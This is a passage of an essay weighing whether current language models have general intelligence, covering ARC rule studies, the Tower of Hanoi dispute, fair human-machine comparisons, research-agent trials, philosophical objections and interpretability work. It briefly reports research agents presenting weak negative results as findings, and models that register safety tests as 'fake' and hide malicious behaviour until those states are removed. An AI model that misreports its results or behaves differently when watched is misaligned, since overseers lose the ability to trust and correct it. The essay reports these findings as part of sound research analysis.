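The true difference may be smaller than these figures suggest. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of these were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's, though they were probably a mix of good and bad rules. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models received numbers, so only the models could sort colours by their numeric codes.

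In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the grid followed from the rule the model stated. Stated rules are therefore at least a reasonable guide to the rules a model used, although the two are not necessarily the same.

When models received the puzzles as images, accuracy on the answer grids understated their ability. With code available, o3 completed 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. Gemini completed 5.8% correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could recognise the rule and still draw the wrong answer.

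### Stating a rule and using it

A model can also define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to decide whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example of its own, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

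Models failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% when editing them. When judging examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The published failure rate for judging is 55% because it uses a scale where guessing counts as 100%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

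The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Most teachers have met students who recite a definition perfectly and then misapply it, so human scores on the same tasks would help. The rhyme example is more convincing because the model correctly identified its own mistake, so it hadn't simply misunderstood rhyme.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought the idea to newer models and to the original ARC puzzles. They gave 400 public tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with two less familiar models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Besides solving each task in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five others:

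- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The three best-known models solved 84–89% of the tasks in the usual way. Each model's rate of succeeding in all five other uses was 25 to 52 percentage points below its usual score. The models' ranking also changed, as Kimi was the weakest on ordinary answers, at 63.4% compared with Claude's 87.6%, but the two were about level when they had to pass everything. On 50 new hand-made tasks, no model succeeded in all five uses more than 8% of the time.

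Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all of them only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from real inconsistency, the researchers took 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had already passed in full. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for testing one use five times. Varying the use therefore finds extra weaknesses, but the effect is much smaller than the overall drop.

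Beger and colleagues also compared the programs models wrote with the models' other responses. On the public tasks, when the program was correct and the other response was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. The researchers present this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program can rarely agree with a wrong response, so the figure was almost bound to be low. It rules out that the model was faithfully applying a mistaken rule, but it doesn't show how common the contradictions are.

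The conditions also made the test somewhat harder for the models. Each use began in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see the program it had written for the same puzzle, and the researchers generally used low reasoning effort. Several team members tried the new tasks to check that they were solvable, but nobody ran a formal human study. Newer models also score much higher than these on ARC-AGI-3. The test would be more informative with GPT-6 Astra and a group of ordinary people.

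### A difficulty test that needed checking

Raising the difficulty can show whether a model has a general method or only knows familiar cases. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, several of whom also worked on GSM-Symbolic, tried this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and taking pairs of people across a river.

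"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write out long reasoning with similar models that don't. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. The reasoning models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle did not help. Many readers took these results as proof that the models could not really reason.

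Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with help from Claude. He made two main objections:

- **Output limits.** The models had to print every move. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which would need over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, far more than the models could produce. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models did well.
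- **Unsolvable items.** In the river puzzle, the boat held three people in the larger versions. With six or more pairs of people, no solution exists, but the models still scored zero for failing to find one.

The objection about the river puzzle is correct. Output limits explain less of the collapse, because listing the moves for ten disks takes only about 10,000 tokens and the models were already failing at around that size. The models' success when Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves is weak evidence of reasoning, because many programming textbooks include a program for the Tower of Hanoi and the models probably saw it in training.

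Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, but the models still struggled at about eight disks. On river puzzles that do have solutions, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Flaws in the test therefore caused most of the collapse on the river puzzle, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi at least partly reflected a real limitation of 2025 models.

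Even a real collapse in scores doesn't show that a model lacks the method. Suppose it makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It will solve seven disks, which take 127 moves, about 88% of the time, ten disks about 36% of the time, and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. Its scores drop sharply even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. A person working without paper would probably show a similar drop, and most people would blame slips of attention. To tell slips from a missing method, a tester would have to look at where the first wrong move occurs and whether the model can recover from it.

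### Comparing people and models fairly

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired chess master can lose to a beginner. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers often treat a difference in performance as a difference in competence without giving people and machines comparable tasks. For example, an image classifier that labels meaningless static "armadillo" looks absurd, but it has to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who have to guess its choice from such a list do much better than chance.

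Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call one version of this mistake anthropocentric bias, which takes two forms. A researcher may assume that a model failed because it lacks the competence, when something else, such as an output limit, caused the failure. Or a researcher may dismiss a successful method merely because people don't use it. The second form is a risk when judging the ConceptARC rules, and Beger and colleagues point out that an unintended rule isn't wrong. Whether it matters in principle how a system reaches its answers is a separate question.

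A fair comparison has to match several conditions:

- **Instructions.** People often get an explanation of the task and a chance to ask questions, so a model should get equally clear instructions.
- **Practice.** If people see worked examples or feedback first, the model should too.
- **Incentives.** Bored volunteers give up early, which is one reason ARC Prize paid its testers for each game they completed. The closest equivalent for a model is its reasoning setting, so a tester who pays people well shouldn't run the model on its lowest one.
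- **Format.** Both sides should receive the task in a form they can handle. At medium effort and without code, o3 solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC tasks as text and 5.6% as images.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed how much practice can affect test results. Earlier researchers had tested whether people and models could choose the right verb in sentences with nested clauses, like "The keys that the man by the cabinets holds are rusty" but with deeper nesting. The models did worse than people, and worse than chance on some of the hardest sentences. But the researchers had given the people instructions and practice with feedback, and had given the models only the sentences.

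Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, which was much less help than the people had received. The model then did better than the people, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The original comparison had mostly measured the effect of training the people but not the model.

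### Trying the ability in real work

Many people who hear that a model has reached AGI want to know whether it can do a job. Astra's results on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam are some evidence, but both tests use tasks their designers prepared in advance. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, came closer to ordinary employment. It used 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human judges compared an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is too old to describe today's models, but it shows how badly a system with high exam scores could do at delivering finished work.

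Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research work that matters a great deal to forecasts of AI progress. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent couldn't have copied the original findings because they were not yet online.

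The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sought dozens of reviews from AI tools. None recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, went much the same way.

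Few benchmarks would reveal these failures, since most provide a fixed goal and a score to improve, whereas a researcher has to notice that an approach isn't working and decide what to try instead.

The study is limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The authors had worked on their questions for months, while the agents had six days. But lack of time or money is not a good excuse for the agents, because both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

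## Deciding whether behaviour is enough evidence of intelligence

Better tests measure a model's abilities more precisely, but most of them record only its behaviour. Some critics think that no behaviour could establish that a machine is intelligent. Yet people judge one another almost entirely by behaviour, and the best-known argument that AGI has arrived rests on judging language models the same way.

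### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each. They set no exact threshold, because they think people can recognise clear cases without one. A human being has general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't. Judging by the passages that Daily Nous and its readers quote, the rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

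1. People credit each other with general intelligence because of how they talk, act and solve problems, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. The same kind of evidence should count equally for a machine.
3. Current language models supply at least as much of this evidence as an ordinary person does.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of that evidence.
5. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

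The fourth step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence. A doctor reasons this way when she diagnoses measles from a rash, a fever and an outbreak at the patient's school. Critics also read the argument this way, including Vannacci in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, the longer Italian version of his letter to *Nature*.

For the third step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues therefore don't demand the third tier, and they judge that the leading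 models have reached the first two.

It is hard to dispute that models have reached the first tier. In the second, their mathematics now goes well beyond an olympiad medal, but there is no agreed test of practical reasoning. Practical reasoning ought to include judgement, and the research agents that gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours did badly at that. Chen and colleagues could answer that most people can't write an acceptable conference paper either. But most people also lack the technical skill, whereas these agents did all the engineering and failed because of their judgement.

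### Objections about what models lack

Chen and colleagues answer a series of objections, each of which names something that people have and models supposedly don't.

The "stochastic parrot" objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. Vannacci summarises the case against this objection, which includes evidence that models have solved new mathematical problems and transferred skills between distant fields. The best reply comes from a commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). He grants that most human work, including science, is interpolation, or filling gaps between known examples, but he sees strong theoretical reasons to think that models can't extrapolate beyond those examples.

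Another commenter finds this distinction almost impossible to apply. A model's input has so many dimensions that nearly any new text counts as extrapolation, and nobody can describe the full range of a training set that covers much of the internet. He cites induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. These work even on a made-up sequence that first appears in the prompt. The claim that models *must* fail on new problems is therefore false, although they may still fail more often than people do.

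Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that language models lack a world model by arguing that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan points out at Daily Nous that this conflicts with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, which they don't discuss. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He could correctly answer questions about what would happen if a glass fell without knowing that they were about glasses. Defining a world model in terms of correct answers also gives the argument no independent support, because correct answers were already the evidence. Theories of grounding address whether a model's words connect to the things they are about.

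The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives an example of what text leaves out. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they never mention in their written opinions. Models learn from the opinions, so they decide cases more like law students than like judges. One of his readers replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, which seems fair, since a brilliant student with only the opinions to read would make the same mistake.

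The objection about agency is stronger. Chen and colleagues answer it with the example of the oracle at Delphi, which spoke only when asked. A commenter at Leiter Reports replies that "general" intelligence has to include coping with situations where nobody has specified the task. On this view, if the user always decides what is worth doing, the general intelligence belongs to the user. A counterargument is that models already set subgoals and return to them after reaching a dead end, and that companies have commercial and safety reasons not to build products that choose their own goals. Those reasons explain why models might lack goals of their own, but the objection still applies to existing models. Its strength depends on whether the definition of AGI requires autonomy, as OpenAI's charter does, or only the ability to answer questions.

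On embodiment, Chen and colleagues point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Will Conner replies at Daily Nous that few serious critics demand a human body, only that a system receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking did all his life. Daniel Story also points out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent when they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it bias when critics include tasks that involve movement. They can escape this by holding that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but then they need a way to tell which tasks are.

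They treat hallucination, the confident production of false information, as no worse than people's false memories and illusions. One reader objects that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, while a model's errors are "completely unpredictable". That description of models is too strong, because Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A better objection is that people have learned to anticipate human mistakes but can't yet anticipate a model's.

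The last objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than models need. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but if both had to learn an unfamiliar game quickly, most people would expect the faster learner to do better, and general intelligence is supposed to cover unfamiliar games. Chollet's definition accounts for this difference because it measures how efficiently a system learns.

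Many of the answers rely on an example of someone or something intelligent that lacks a particular feature, such as Hawking for movement, the oracle for goals and the slow chess master for efficiency. One commenter adds patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't form lasting memories. But none of these examples lacks all the features at once, as critics say a language model does. Even if no single feature is necessary for intelligence, lacking all of them could still matter.

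### The look-up table

The oldest objection to the argument concerns the step from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version in 1981. He described a machine containing a table of every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply to each. The machine would pass a Turing test of that length just by looking up the conversation so far and printing the reply. Tim Maudlin raises the same case against Chen and colleagues and concludes that only the people who wrote the table were intelligent.

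Nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible conversations of just 100 tokens, while the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it is beside the point, because the example only has to show that correct behaviour and intelligence are different things. It does show this, since no definition of intelligence based only on inputs and outputs can be right if the table is unintelligent.

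Intelligence can be the best explanation of behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't guarantee it, just as measles can be the best explanation of a rash even though other diseases also cause rashes. The inference depends on whether the alternative is plausible in the case at hand, and a pure look-up table is not. A model with a trillion weights stores around 10^13 bits, so it can't hold a separate reply for each of 10^470 conversations. It has to construct most of its replies in some other way, but it could still rely on a great many memorised fragments and shortcuts to do so. Defenders of the inference have to rule out that possibility.

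Maudlin goes further and says language models are now proof that an unintelligent system with good outputs needn't be bigger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that we know, without having to infer it, that computers only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares this to the magicians Penn and Teller. Nobody weighs up evidence before concluding that they only simulate magic, because everyone knows that they use sleight of hand. He also objects that the definition used by Chen and colleagues is too broad to separate real intelligence from imitation, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite.

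The complaint about the definition has some force, since the look-up table would satisfy that definition. The comparison with magic is weaker. When a magician appears to saw a woman in half, anyone who looks inside the box can see that she is still whole. But a program that produces a proof has produced an actual proof, which software can check line by line, so it is much less obvious what the simulation leaves out. Feser answers that the machine does not grasp what the proof means, so his argument depends on a theory of meaning that he would have to defend separately.

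### What a system's origin adds

Maudlin has a better argument that doesn't depend on impossible machines. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit and that some might be on the shelves, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin thinks it is similarly reasonable, not biased, to treat identical behaviour differently when it comes from a person and from a machine that engineers built to produce it.

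Probability theory supports him. The odds that a system has an ability, after it shows some behaviour, are

odds after = odds before × [P(behaviour | ability) ÷ P(behaviour | no ability)]

Suppose that 95% of people who understand a subject pass an exam in it, and that 5% of those who don't understand it also pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person understands the subject by 19. Now suppose that a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar exams, so that it would pass 80% of the time without understanding the subject and 95% of the time with understanding. Its pass multiplies the odds by only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. An examiner who started at even odds should end up 95% confident that the person understands the subject and 54% confident that the model does.

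In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar point more strongly, calling it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. He makes an exception for computer code, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to distinguish from one that can. The formula explains this exception. Training on text makes fluent conversation likely whether or not a model understands anything, so fluency barely changes the odds that it does. Training does much less to raise the chance of a correct solution to an unsolved problem, so such a solution remains good evidence of mathematical ability.

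Maudlin doesn't go this far. When a reader asked whether any performance could be good enough to count by itself, he answered "No, of course not" and referred back to the look-up table. But the table shows only that behaviour can't prove intelligence, which leaves open how strong behavioural evidence could be.

Origin also matters because a short sample of behaviour supports conclusions about many untested abilities in a person but not in a model. Chen and colleagues correctly note that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models provide, but we can do so because we already know a great deal about people. After five minutes with a stranger, you can assume that she will remember the conversation tomorrow, because nearly everyone who can hold a conversation will. The same assumption about GPT-5 would have been wrong, since Hendrycks and colleagues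 gave it zero for storing new memories. A tester therefore has to check a model's abilities one by one, and the second step of the argument, that the same evidence should count equally, fails as it stands.

The best explanation also has to cover the failures. General intelligence explains why a model can solve hard problems in many fields, but not why the same model subtracts small kiwis from a total or presents a weak result as a finding. A complete absence of intelligence would explain the failures but not the successes. Keller and Eisenmann trace the mistake of denying all intelligence to the idea that cognition is all or nothing, so that one striking failure shows that an ability is absent. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's short response to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and answers their title question yes in one sense and no in another.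 A very uneven set of real abilities fits the evidence better than either extreme. Chen and colleagues could reply that people's abilities are uneven too, and the disagreement would then be about how much unevenness the word "general" allows.

### Whether the training rule explains the behaviour

Vannacci objects to comparing people and models by their outputs as if both were black boxes. He argues that intelligence is the best available explanation for human cognitive behaviour because nobody has another one. For models, he says, statistical optimisation of token prediction is already a sufficient explanation. He concludes that establishing AGI would require cognitive behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

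His argument depends on what the training rule explains. The rule explains why a model produces plausible text rather than noise, and why its weights changed as they did, but not why one model can do something that another can't. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both learned by predicting the next token, but GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers and GPT-2 could hardly reason. Both used the same rule, so the difference must come from what each network learned, which depended on its size and its training text. The rule would have been just as compatible with GPT-3 failing at addition, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

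If researchers traced every calculation in a model and could predict each output, Vannacci's test would count the model as unintelligent, because its mechanism would account for everything it did. But a finished neuroscience would account for everything people do in the same way, so the test would then count people as unintelligent too. No physical system could pass the test, since its behaviour always comes from its mechanism.

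Vannacci could answer this objection with his claim that we formed the concept of intelligence by studying people, so a complete neuroscience would explain human intelligence without showing that people lack it. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The difference would now be that models, unlike people, have the wrong kind of mechanism, rather than that only models have a sufficient explanation. Someone would then have to say what makes the mechanism wrong.

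Some discoveries about how a system works do explain away its apparent intelligence. In the eighteenth century, audiences marvelled at the Turk, a chess-playing automaton, until people learned that a human player was hiding in the cabinet. In a smaller example, Claude Sonnet 4 used a number-sorting shortcut on a coloured-grid puzzle. Once the tester knows about the shortcut, the correct answer is no longer evidence that the model understood the puzzle. In both cases, people found a particular process that lacked the ability in question. Saying that a language model predicts tokens is too general to identify such a process.

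*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a related comparison between how people and models explain their answers. People give reasons, but they don't report the firing of their neurons and can't directly observe the mechanism that produced the answer. A model also gives plausible reasons rather than a record of its internal activity, and critics sometimes complain that it therefore can't explain itself. Because people share this limitation, it can't by itself disqualify models, though a person's or a model's stated reasons may still be false.

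Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, give the fullest answer to the view that models are "just" next-token predictors. They borrow the name "Justaism" for arguments that dismiss a system as "just" something simple without saying what it lacks. They suggest that the same reasoning would make humans "next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants. Yet that simple criterion produced creatures that can do algebra. A simple training objective can likewise produce a complicated system if learning complicated things helps meet the objective.

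They also describe how learning to predict text might lead a network to represent the writers' goals. People with goals wrote most of the training text, and a network that represents those goals should predict it better, just as it is easier to finish someone's sentence if you know what she is trying to say. Most current models have also had further training, so describing them as trained only to predict text is often wrong.

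The comparison with evolution has limits, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge several. The world in which humans evolved may have offered more to learn from than online text does, and competition for resources may have favoured thinking in ways that prediction does not. Their suggestion that brains, too, may run on simple predictive objectives relies on theories that scientists still debate. Most importantly, they offer no positive argument that models think. They show that describing models as "just" predicting text does not establish that they can't think, but they explicitly do not address the more serious objection that a system can master the form of language without its meaning.

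Another version of Justaism is that a model is "just a machine". If "cognition" means something only humans can do, then machines lack it by definition, and we learn nothing about them by saying so. Hussain and colleagues compare this objection to the old reluctance to credit animals with emotions or self-awareness, which researchers gave up because the evidence accumulated and the wider concepts proved useful.

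### Similar answers from different processes

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success on tests with flexible competence in the world. They say that a match in behaviour gives no insight into whether a system can judge, correct its errors or generalise reliably, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen. Nobody takes this as proof of flexible reasoning.

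Some of their other evidence is already dated. They play down the proofs that models had found by early 2026, partly on the grounds that some open problems remain unsolved only because few people have worked on them. Astra has since solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and a lack of attention to those problems can't explain that. They also cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption, cost and regulation could keep the gain small even if the systems were very capable.

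Their main evidence about models is a study of how models judge news sources, described in the preprint *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 7,715 English-language news sites, half of which the rating company NewsGuard considered reliable, and kept 2,302 after removing inactive sites and those with too little text. They gave the text of each homepage to Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and asked each model to label the site reliable or unreliable, guess its politics and list keywords that explained the verdict. They did not give the models a definition of reliability.

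The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini also rejected 33% of the reliable ones. A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, rated 977 of the sites on three grades. The models agreed with it on more than 90% of the sites in the top and bottom grades. GPT-4o mini called 75% of the sites in the middle grade unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini divided them about evenly. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right. Their keywords for unreliable sites included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state", and those for reliable sites included "local news".

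The version published later in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* added a comparison with people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that people often lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict when the evidence was mixed, while models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. They say the models replace the evaluation of evidence with plausible text, and they call this "epistemia", a word Quattrociocchi also uses for the reader's confusion.

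The preprint gives good reason to doubt that these models judged news sites the way NewsGuard does. But some of the disagreement comes from the study's design. NewsGuard considers things like corrections policies, which a homepage may not show, and a model that can answer only "reliable" or "unreliable" has no correct label for a site in the middle. The models were also small or older. And the models generated the keywords to explain their own verdicts, so the keywords may not reflect what determined those verdicts.

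The study also counts against the claim that behaviour gives no insight into processes. Loru and colleagues found the difference without looking inside the models, by asking for more behaviour, including reasons, political labels and verdicts on harder cases. They would have missed it if they had compared only final answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another difference that only wider observation can reveal, the "knowing-doing gap" between what models say in text and what they do when they act as agents. These cases show that a narrow sample of behaviour is poor evidence, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw.

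### Evidence from inside the models

If different processes can produce the same answers, researchers can also examine the processes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, is a recent attempt. It starts from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's work is unconscious, and that a small amount of information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared "global workspace". The researchers looked for something with a similar role in Claude.

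At each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The final version of the list determines the next token. To interpret an earlier version, h at layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change to it would alter the final list, both at that token and at later ones. They then averaged the effect over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

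The researchers' method, called the Jacobian lens, applies J(ℓ) to a list of numbers representing the model's internal state. The model's usual last step then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the state tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging picks out what the state generally leads to, rather than what happened in one conversation.

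When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the count. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" among its internal states as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". Interfering with these states produced more important results. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In a different experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the related internal states.

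This bears on the dispute over "just prediction". The final output is still a prediction, but unlike a look-up table, the model reaches it through intermediate states that it can use for several purposes. Removing these states damages reasoning more than fluency. The research also found a new problem with relying on behaviour alone, which is that a model may behave differently if it registers that it is in a test. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these states could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

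*Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution about all such findings. It criticises the excitement over an earlier paper by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to read the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of the Llama 2 model. Many people took this to mean that the model had learned a map of the world.

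Altmeyer and colleagues tried the same thing with a small, untrained network. They fed it noisy coordinates and other facts about places, mixed with random numbers, and a probe could still recover a rough map from its internal state. They also applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to interest rates on US government bonds. The first two components closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, though nobody thinks the method understands economics. They conclude that "meaningful" patterns are no evidence of AGI, because much simpler systems have them too.

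The untrained network is an imperfect comparison, because the researchers put the coordinates into it, while Llama 2 received only place names and had to supply the rest from its training. But the experiment shows that reading information from a network doesn't establish that the network uses it. The newer work is stronger on this point because Gurnee and colleagues changed the internal states and observed what happened to the model's reasoning, whereas a probe only finds a correlation.

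Their evidence has limits. They studied their own company's models and describe the lens as an imperfect tool. It mostly detects concepts that a single token can express, and its output makes little sense in roughly the first third of the layers. They don't claim that Claude has the brain's whole architecture, which involves signals that loop back between regions, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, examined the findings over several rounds of discussion, and the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but a separate team would still have to repeat the experiments.

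McDermott's warning about hopeful names applies to "workspace" too. Without that name, the finding is that a small set of internal states affects what the model can say and how well it reasons. This makes it more likely that some of the model's correct answers come from something that deserves to be called reasoning. It can't show how general that reasoning is, because a model could have these states and still be unable to run a research project. Finding that out would still require testing the model's behaviour.

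## Assessing whether a language model's words are grounded

A language model can generate the statements that lemons are sour and that people squeeze them over fish, and it may do so through something that deserves to be called reasoning. But its word "lemon" could still have no connection to lemons except the one its readers supply. Whether critics are right that language models lack grounding depends largely on which kind of connection between a word and its object they mean.

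### The dictionary problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and illustrated it with a dictionary. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters they look up leads only to more strings, and they could continue indefinitely without learning what any of them stands for.

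English dictionaries have the same difficulty. A dictionary might define "lemon" as a sour yellow fruit and "yellow" as the colour of a ripe lemon, which helps only a reader who already knows one of the two words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of links between words and shows that, because of such circles, nobody can learn every word from definitions. A reader has to learn some words another way and can then learn the rest from definitions alone. For example, someone who already knew "sour", "yellow" and "fruit" could learn "lemon" from the dictionary. So solving Harnad's problem doesn't require experience of everything we can name.

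Harnad asked how meaning could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He thought the starting words had to come from the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his proposal, in which a system keeps copies of what reaches its sensors and reduces them to the features that separate one category from another, such as lemons from limes. The system names these categories and combines the names to build the rest of its vocabulary.

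Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Language models instead turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The vectors for "lemon" and "lime" are therefore similar, whereas the symbols in older programs were arbitrary. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the original difficulty remains, because the vectors still reflect only how words relate to other words. They call this new version the vector grounding problem.

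### Three meanings of "grounded"

Coelho Mollo and Millière found researchers using "grounding" in five different ways. Two of these concern links from words to other words and from words to a store of facts. The other three do most of the work in arguments about AGI:

- Reference: the word "lemon" picks out lemons, so a sentence containing it can be true or false of them.
- Perception and action: inside the system, the word has links to how lemons look, smell and feel, and to what one does with them.
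- Shared use: speakers settle between them what they mean by the word and correct each other when they diverge.

A word can be grounded in one of these ways and not in another. Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, but people can still refer to it when they talk. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine the opposite case, a network trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people perceive and do. The network would link "lemon" to sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But because it would have learned only from recordings, those links alone wouldn't settle whether its word refers to anything.

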